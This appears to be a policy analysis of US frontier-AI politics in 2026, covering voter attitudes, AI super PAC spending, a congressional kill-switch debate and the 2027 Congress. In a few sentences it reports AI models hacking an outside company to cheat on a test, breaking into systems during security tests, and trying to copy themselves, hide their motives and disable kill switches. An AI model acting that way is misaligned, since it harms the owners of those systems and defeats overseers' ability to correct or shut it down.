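Fiefia's primary was one test of how voters treat the sponsor of a frontier AI bill. How much other lawmakers can gain or lose from such a bill depends on how many voters care about the subject and who will spend money because of it. Both matter more near an election, when voters pay more attention and donors can threaten to fund an actual opponent.

### How much voters cared about AI

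Americans have grown more worried about AI. In 2021, 37% told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. By June 2026 the figure was 52%, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

Worry about an issue is different from its salience, the weight people give it when they choose a candidate. In June, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* on a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. The survey found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

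By November, AI seemed to matter much more to voters. In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also put the share above half, but reported that data centres were not voters' most crucial issue. But according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

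These results are compatible because the questions differed. A voter can call several issues a major factor, while Cygnal's figure seems to count only people who named AI as their top issue. The smaller number is probably closer to the share of votes that a single bill could change. In a House race with 300,000 voters, 1% is 3,000 people, and they would not all be on the same side. The larger number still matters to candidates because opponents and reporters will keep raising a subject that half the electorate calls important.

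### Data centres and frontier risk

The exit-poll question covered AI and data centres together, and most of the campaign was about data centres. In the same poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. On 3 November the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Mills reported, and areas that voted for restrictions differed little by party. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all campaigned on a hard line against data centres.

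Job losses were the other common worry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan ask what AI would do to the careers they were just starting. He thought voters were less angry about any particular use of AI than about a world changing faster than they could control.

None of these concerns is about a developer losing control of a model or a model helping someone build a weapon, and a published safety framework would not lower electricity bills. Public anger could still help a frontier bill by giving lawmakers a way to look tough on AI companies without stopping a construction project their district wants. It could also push frontier bills aside if members decide that a bill on electricity prices would better address their voters' concerns.

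Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democrats therefore had more to gain from an unresolved fight over data centres than from one over frontier safety.

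Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. This is weak evidence that they lost because of their views on AI. It was a very bad year for the party, and judging the effect of those views would also require knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who won.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. Two rival networks of super PACs formed around AI policy. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost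 in South Carolina*, 2026). In April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, was founded some months later to counter it. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, runs Public First. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money is not used on elections. Both networks say they support some regulation, and each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. They disagree most sharply over preemption.

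AI super PACs had spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats by Election Day, according to federal filings compiled in White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). About $50 million of that helped Democrats. The total is small compared with the $3.69 billion that all outside groups reported spending on the year's congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

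Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Another reason may be that money goes further in a primary, where fewer people vote and, in a safe seat, the winner is almost certain to go to Congress. Lawmakers in safe seats therefore face the most electoral risk in the primary, which in 2026 fell between March and September depending on the state.

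The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. Before the Texas primary in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The group would presumably have mentioned its views on regulation if it had expected voters to share them.

In the general election, the industry's opponents were the ones who talked about AI. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. Stan noted that in October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

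### Sponsors who ran for higher office

At least four state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI bills sought a higher office in 2026.

| Candidate | Frontier bill | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York's RAISE Act, lead Assembly sponsor | June primary for a US House seat in Manhattan | Lost, in second place |
| Micah Lasher (D) | RAISE Act, co-sponsor | Same primary | Won with 39% |
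| Doug Fiefia (R) | Utah's HB 286, sponsor | June primary for the state Senate | Won with 69.5% |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California's SB 1047 and SB 53, author | November election for a US House seat in San Francisco | Won |

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of the industry. By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was entering the race with $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)).

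Rogelberg reported that by the end of the race, groups in favour of AI safety rules had spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. Other totals differ because they count different groups. Sledge's total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks.

The result is weak evidence that sponsoring AI regulation hurts a candidate, because Lasher, the winner, had co-sponsored the same bill and also wanted a moratorium on building data centres. He was also the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be taking his cues from them.

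The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). But Calvin was on Bores's side, and a little-known candidate would normally gain support during a campaign, especially with $19 million of help. Nobody can tell how much the attacks mattered without polls from an otherwise identical race that didn't have them.

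The political risk of sponsoring a bill also depends on who defends the sponsor. More than twice as much was spent supporting Bores as opposing him, but a legislator in a less prominent race could not count on similar help. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

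There is little sign that the advertising against Bores deterred legislators in Illinois, whose House passed SB 315 unanimously while the ads were running. But OpenAI supported that bill, so House members had less reason to fear similar ads. The timing of Governor Hochul's rewrite in New York fits the deterrence theory better, though she had other reasons for it.

Wiener's race was quieter. In late June, after California's primary, Kovacevich said the New York contest was the only one in the country where both sides of the AI industry had fought over the same seat. Wiener was running for the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. She endorsed his opponent, the city supervisor Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional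 race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

Wiener wrote SB 1047, the country's most contested frontier bill, and won in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. But he was a long-serving local legislator running for an open seat against another Democrat, and voters may have hardly thought about the bill. All four candidates ran in places where one party dominates, and nobody has yet tested whether sponsoring a frontier bill hurts a candidate in a closely divided district.

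### The cryptocurrency precedent

The AI networks copied a strategy that had apparently worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on 67 seats. They spent the most, $40 million, on the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown lost. Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Banking Committee and was a leading critic of the industry. The main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, quickly claimed credit for his defeat. The industry also spent about $10 million each to help Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate seats.

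Eight months after that election, on 18 July 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, one of the industry's main goals. It created federal rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against the dollar. Senate Democrats had blocked an earlier version in May. In June, 18 of them, including Slotkin and Gallego, voted for an amended one.

The order of events fits the idea that money in one election produces a law in the next odd-numbered year. But Republicans, who had just won control of Washington, also wanted the law, and its supporters had a text that the industry largely agreed on. The crypto groups had also mostly backed likely winners, so their candidates' wins are weak evidence of the industry's power. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an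 advocacy group, had been given at least a 75% chance of winning.

In 2026 the crypto industry spent about $1 million on each of three House Democrats in safe or likely seats who had already voted for the GENIUS Act and the industry's other priority, the Clarity Act. A lawmaker who sees colleagues rewarded this way has a reason to vote with the industry next time, even in a year without an election.

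The threat of industry spending weakened in 2026. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million against him. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million was spent backing candidates who lost (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its money. If so, the AI networks will go into 2027 with less leverage than the crypto industry had in 2025. They also disagree about what they want, so a lawmaker who offends one side may win the support of the other.

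### Whether money buys votes or meetings

Political scientists have usually found no effect of donations on how members of Congress vote. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of the question. In about three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes away from the donor's position. Most such studies have trouble separating cause from effect, because donors give to members who already agree with them.

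*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided that problem with a field experiment. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who lived in the district and had donated to campaigns. It told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times more often in those offices. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference must come from that information, apart from sampling error.

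The experiment measured who got a meeting but did not test whether the meeting changed a vote. It also concerned ordinary donors, whereas a super PAC spends independently and can spend against a member. Access could still matter a great deal to frontier AI bills, because a few people settled much of their content in private, as with the rewrite of the RAISE Act. WYSU (2026) quoted Michael Beckel of the campaign finance group Issue One as saying that such spending helps shape "who is at the table" when legislators write a law.

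Studies of recorded votes would miss most of this influence and any influence on the federal frontier bills, which never reached a vote. If donors did persuade a committee chair to leave the FRONTIER Act off the agenda, there would be no vote to compare with their donations.

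## AI incidents that arrive close to an election

Party leaders and committee chairs can leave a bill off the agenda when few people are asking about it. That became harder in September 2026, when people who had built frontier models publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. The midterms were eight weeks away, and the House planned to work for only four more days before them. Congress passed no AI safety law in that time, though it has sometimes acted very quickly after a shock.

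### Policy windows and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why Congress takes up some problems and ignores others that are just as serious. He drew on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three processes that run more or less separately. An accident or a worsening statistic persuades people that they have a problem. Specialists work on proposals, often years before any politician wants one. The politics shifts as voters change their minds and new people take office. A major law becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and receptive politics coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so advocates need a proposal before one opens.

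The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because anyone looking back at a failed bill can find something that was missing. It is still a useful checklist for comparing cases.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied focusing events, which are sudden, widely noticed events that do harm or reveal a danger of worse. It compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they changed policy mostly where organised groups were ready to use them. Before the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, for example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about an oil spill law, partly over whether it should override stricter state rules. After the spill, Congress let states keep their stricter rules, and President George H. W. Bush signed the law in August 1990, 80 days before the midterms.

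That took 17 months. Legislators don't have that long when an event happens just before a recess, and leaders who dislike the bills only have to wait until members go home.

### The summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, to get the answers to a hacking test they were taking, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Within days, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office said the bill would require the largest developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident.

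Then, between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The company described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On 10 August, 19 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate hearings with the chief executives of both companies, MeriTalk reported.

When the House returned from its summer break, it voted 370 to 48 to fund the government until 11 December, according to PBS's *After long break House returns to a changing political landscape*. With that vote, members dealt early with the one September deadline that could have kept them in Washington. Wu (2026) reported in *House Republicans may stick around* on 2 September that some Republicans talked of staying longer to finish the defence bill, but not to work on AI.

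### September 2026

A week later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that the industry was rushing to build AI systems that could improve themselves and then destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist still at the company, responded that the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic had no plan for dealing with it. Both statements appear in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Current and former OpenAI employees also spoke out, according to Solender.

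These were opinions, and Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate. They carried weight because the speakers had inside knowledge of the systems and because the summer's incidents had made loss of control easier to imagine. But nobody had died in those incidents, whereas the disasters Birkland studied, such as oil spills and hurricanes, have victims in a known place who organise and phone their representatives.

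The House was due back on Monday 14 September and planned to leave again that Thursday until 9 November. On 11 September Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter that asked Johnson to recall members at once and keep them in session until they had advanced AI safeguards, according to *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026). Trahan and Lieu had signed it. In March a reporter had described Lieu as wanting to wait for 2027, so either the warnings had changed his mind or he saw no harm in asking for something Johnson was sure to refuse.

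Johnson responded that Sunday, saying that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that "It's got to be done right" (Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). On Tuesday he said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. But the two bills Liccardo put forward in his letter, the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, would not have imposed a moratorium.

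On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old evaluation bill. They wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do, and that industry-led testing was not enough. Under the bill's text, the Department of Energy would have had 90 days to start testing models and 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. If the bill had become law on 17 September, testing would have begun by 16 December, and the recommendations would have reached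 Congress by September 2027.

The Senate's Republican leaders were not planning a vote on it. John Thune was still working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar and wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect anything to be ready in time. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday.

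The only attempt to pass a bill came on Wednesday 16 September, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Under that procedure, a bill passes at once if no senator objects. The Act would have required a "kill switch" in any advanced model sold in the United States. Companies would have controlled the switch, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill let the government order shutdowns.

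Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, ended the attempt by objecting. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy rejected that because another study could cause more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

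Paul's single objection is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Kennedy gave a better indication when he told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for action. He had already told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. Even if Paul had not objected, the House would have had one working day left to pass the same text.

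Also on Wednesday, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, signed a letter asking Johnson to cancel the recess (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). "We have legislative proposals ready," Trahan said. Johnson let members leave as planned.

The letter fits the theory of blame. Democrats were seven weeks from an election, had a popular complaint and a slogan, and could count on Johnson to refuse. They may also have sincerely wanted what they asked for, since the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act both had Republican sponsors. Lieu and Gallego were also preparing for the request to fail. Gallego's select committee would have started with the next Congress, and Lieu had privately proposed a similar one to Democratic leaders if the party won the House.

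The Senate was still meeting on 30 September, when Hawley chaired a hearing on who should be liable for rogue AI agents. This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack into systems (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). By then the House had been gone for almost two weeks, so the bill could not become law before the election.

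### Three crises that did produce laws

Congress has passed laws within weeks of a crisis, and it once did so when an election was much closer than it was after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

| Event | Days from event to next federal election | Days from event to law | Was a text ready? | Did the president want a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 420 | 45 (PATRIOT Act, 26 October) | Largely; the Justice Department sent a draft within nine days | Yes |
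| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 50 | 18 (bank rescue, 3 October) | In outline; the Treasury had a plan on file | Yes |
| School shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 24 May 2022 | 168 | 32 (gun law, 25 June) | No | Yes, and a stronger one |
| AI warnings, 9 September 2026 | 55 | No law before the election | Several rival bills | No |

The 2008 case is the closest in timing, because the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed 50 days before a presidential election. Treasury staff had written a contingency plan that April for buying banks' bad mortgage assets, and five days after the collapse the administration sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion. The House voted down the rescue bill on 29 September, by 228 to 205. Nate Silver of the polling site FiveThirtyEight found that only 8 of 38 members in close races had supported it, while the other members had split almost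 evenly. That is strong evidence that a nearby election can make politicians refuse a bill that their own leaders call urgent.

The rescue passed four days later anyway, with 58 more votes. Share prices had fallen about 7% on the day of the first vote, so members could see the effect of rejecting it, and the Senate had added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance. Leaders of both parties wanted the bill, as did President George W. Bush and both candidates to succeed him. Congress had hoped to adjourn on 26 September, but its leaders kept it in session.

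The PATRIOT Act expanded the government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks. The Justice Department could write its draft quickly because officials had wanted many of the powers for years. The next election was more than a year away, so timing was no obstacle, and only one senator voted against the final bill.

The gun law shows that a bill need not be drafted before the incident that prompts it. After the murder of 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, a small group of senators led by Murphy and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, agreed on principles by 12 June and published a bill on 21 June. It funded mental health services and state laws that let courts take guns from dangerous people, and it tightened checks on buyers under 21. President Biden had asked for much more, including a ban on assault weapons. Senate leaders wanted to finish before the July recess, so the Senate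 passed the bill on 23 June.

The election still affected which senators voted for the gun law. Of the 15 Republicans who did, only two, Lisa Murkowski and Todd Young, were running for re-election that November, and four were retiring.

### What was missing in 2026

September 2026 plainly met only one of Kingdon's three conditions, the problem. Proposals existed, but none had wide support. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided within their own parties. The warnings did not unite them on preemption either. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The alarm had raised the minimum these groups would accept, and their letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories,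 also asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

That disagreement slowed things down, but the gun negotiators started with no text and finished in a month. In 2026 Congress lacked a receptive president and leadership. In each of the three earlier crises, the president wanted a law and the leaders of both chambers made time for one. In 2026 the president denied that there was a problem, the Speaker sent members home, and the Senate majority leader was unsure that his own bill would advance. The calendar made it easy to refuse, but leaders decide when to recess, and in 2008 they changed their plans with less time left before the election.

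All three cases ended in a law, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama pressed for wider background checks on gun buyers. A bipartisan text was ready by April 2013, 18 months before the next election, but it got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. A president's support is therefore not enough to pass a law quickly, though a fast law is very unlikely without it.

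If the same warnings came in March 2027, members would have time for hearings and committee votes, which might persuade some of them. The warnings alone would not change Trump's mind.

### Laws written in a hurry

Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy", according to Fox News, and the record of crisis laws partly supports him. The House passed the final PATRIOT Act one day after its sponsors introduced that version. The government later used one section of the act to collect the phone records of most Americans, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised this. Congress ended the programme that year. In 2008 Congress authorised the Treasury to buy bad mortgage assets, but 11 days after Bush signed the law, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead. Many economists preferred the second plan,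 but it was not the one Congress had debated.

The AI bills of 2026 had similar problems. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that exceeded its operator's 200-word limit would qualify. The bill also does not say how a developer could lawfully release a model in the 90 days before the testing programme has to exist. Kill switches also pose a technical problem, because AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch, as Semafor pointed out.

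Congress could have corrected flaws like these in committee. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had been with the Senate Commerce Committee for almost a year when Coxon resigned, and the committee had not voted on it. The bill's seven-year expiry date is another safeguard, but a weak one, judging by the PATRIOT Act. Congress set 16 of that law's surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent.

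## The 2027-2028 Congress: majorities, filibuster and veto

When the 120th Congress opens on 3 January 2027, Democrats will control the floor agenda in both chambers and run the committees that left the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act without a vote. To enact a frontier AI bill, they will still need votes from some Republican senators, and then either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override his veto.

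### The seats and the votes

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, their largest majority since the 1990 election, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They gained nine seats in the Senate and will hold it 56 to 44, counting two independents who caucus with them, according to Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026).

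Three House seats were still undecided in early December. A Democrat led by 324 votes in a Minnesota recount due to finish on 8 December, and two Louisiana districts were to hold runoffs on 12 December, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). Democrats will therefore start with 259 to 262 seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
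| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The override figures apply when every member votes, and every three absences lower them by two. Cloture takes 60 votes however many senators are present.

Overriding a veto would be harder in the Senate, where Democrats would need a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where they would need about one in six. These counts assume that no Democrat defects, though many of the incoming senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

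Four Republican votes for cloture look attainable. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have sponsored bills that put safety duties on developers, and Todd Young co-wrote the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute. John Thune and Ted Cruz were discussing a federal power to block dangerous models as recently as September. But they wanted preemption of state laws in return, and the bills Democrats were preparing by December would leave stronger state laws in place.

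An override looks much further off. By December, five House Republicans had publicly helped write a frontier bill: the three sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act; Nathaniel Moran, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu; and Celeste Maloy of Utah, who was drafting the SAFE AI Act. Even if all five kept their seats, Democrats would need at least 23 more Republicans. Others may be sympathetic, but voting for a bill is much easier than voting to override a veto by a president of their own party.

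Democrats could also weaken the filibuster by a simple majority vote, as the Senate did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. This would achieve little on AI before 2029, because they would still need 11 Republicans to override a veto, even though they would no longer need four to pass a bill.

### The AI plans in the leadership race

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats in November and made AI a large part of the contest. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He wanted to change procedures that let bills sit indefinitely when powerful companies oppose them.

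Chris Van Hollen's plan had three parts (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Senate would pass bipartisan AI bills, the two chambers would set up a joint committee on AI, and existing committees would increase their oversight of the industry. The bills would require independent evaluations of the leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create. They would also prohibit AI systems from building more capable successors, known as recursive self-improvement, where this could let AI agents escape human control.

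Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an agenda to "hit the ground running" in January, and promised comprehensive legislation on the risks to security, workers and consumers. The statement did not specify developers' duties. At an event after the election, Schumer named the effect of data centres on household energy bills as a priority, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

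Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, according to NBC News figures carried by Xinhua. The result is weak evidence of what Senate Democrats want on AI. MPR News reported that senators were also weighing their own chances of promotion and whether they wanted a younger spokesman, and that some kept quiet while negotiating for committee seats.

A frontier AI bill will have to compete for time whichever party leads. ABC News reported that House and Senate Democrats have planned a 100-day agenda that begins with reversing Medicaid cuts and restoring health insurance tax credits. They also have government funding to negotiate and investigations of the administration to run.

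### What needs a law and what needs only a committee

John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates for leader on 19 November, asking for a "day-one plan" covering outside evaluation of AI systems, cyber and biological risks, and rules to hold companies accountable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider a select committee on AI. In an interview that month, he compared frontier models to nuclear weapons and airplanes, which the government regulates closely (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

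Senator Ruben Gallego had already asked for a select committee in September. His office said it would cover issues ranging from national security to children, privacy and energy. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). By late November, Senate Democrats were openly debating the quickest way to set up guardrails (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

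Supporters argue that AI falls under nearly every existing committee, so no single chair is responsible for it. A new panel would take over part of what existing committees cover, and Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, wrote that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule one out, and Schumer had not said where he stood on Van Hollen's joint committee.

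House Democrats had the same argument in 2007, after their party last took control of Congress under a Republican president. Nancy Pelosi, the new Speaker, wanted a select committee on climate change, and John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, resisted. They settled on a committee that could hold hearings but not write bills. The climate bill that the House passed two years later came from Energy and Commerce. An AI committee set up on the same terms would attract publicity, but the chairs of the existing committees would still decide whether a bill advanced.

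The table separates the proposals that the president can stop from those that he can't.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it takes | President can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings, subpoenas and document requests | Incoming committee chairs; Van Hollen | A majority on an existing committee | No |
| House select committee | Lieu, who suggested it privately before the election | A majority vote of the House | No |
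| Senate select committee | Gallego, Luján, Hickenlooper | A Senate resolution, which opponents can filibuster | No |
| Joint committee | Van Hollen | A resolution that both chambers pass, which opponents can filibuster in the Senate | No |
| Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment | Van Hollen | Money in an annual spending bill | Yes, but only with the rest of the bill |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, and a separate bill on liability | Trahan | A new law | Yes |
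| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | A new law | Yes |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Van Hollen; Hickenlooper would consider one | A new law | Yes |

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science until 1995, when Republicans stopped funding it. They never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could revive the office by funding it in a spending bill.

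The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in early December, but Maloy's involvement gave it the Republican backing that Trahan's revision lacked.

Democrats can investigate AI companies without the president's approval. Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee, and other senior Democrats wrote in October to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking about their security and any unintended actions by their AI tools. They couldn't compel answers as members of the minority, but they will be able to from January. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has called for AI executives to testify under oath, according to Claims Journal. Hearings can also produce evidence for a later bill, though they can't make a developer test a model or report an incident to a regulator.

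### The president until January 2029

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, 17 days after the 120th Congress does, so every bill that Congress passes will go to him. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and three days after the election he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, Claims Journal reported.

His position also matters after a bill becomes law, because his appointees would carry it out. The July FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. That official would license the outside assessors and write three sets of rules, each within 180 days, including rules on the minimum contents of a safety framework, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order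 a company to act against a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office.

Officials who think such rules unnecessary could write weak ones or rarely use the shutdown power. Some Democrats might also worry that the administration would use the power to punish a company it disliked. Either fear gives them a reason to wait for 2029 even if Trump would sign a bill. A compromise could address both fears by putting more duties in the statute and leaving less to officials, but the text would be longer and harder to agree on.

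### Whether the veto produces a compromise

Londono, at the Cato Institute, argues that the prospect of a veto will push Democrats towards lighter rules, and past veto threats give this some support. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) examined important bills passed under divided government after the Second World War. It found that when presidents threatened a veto, Congress usually made concessions, and presidents then usually signed the bill.

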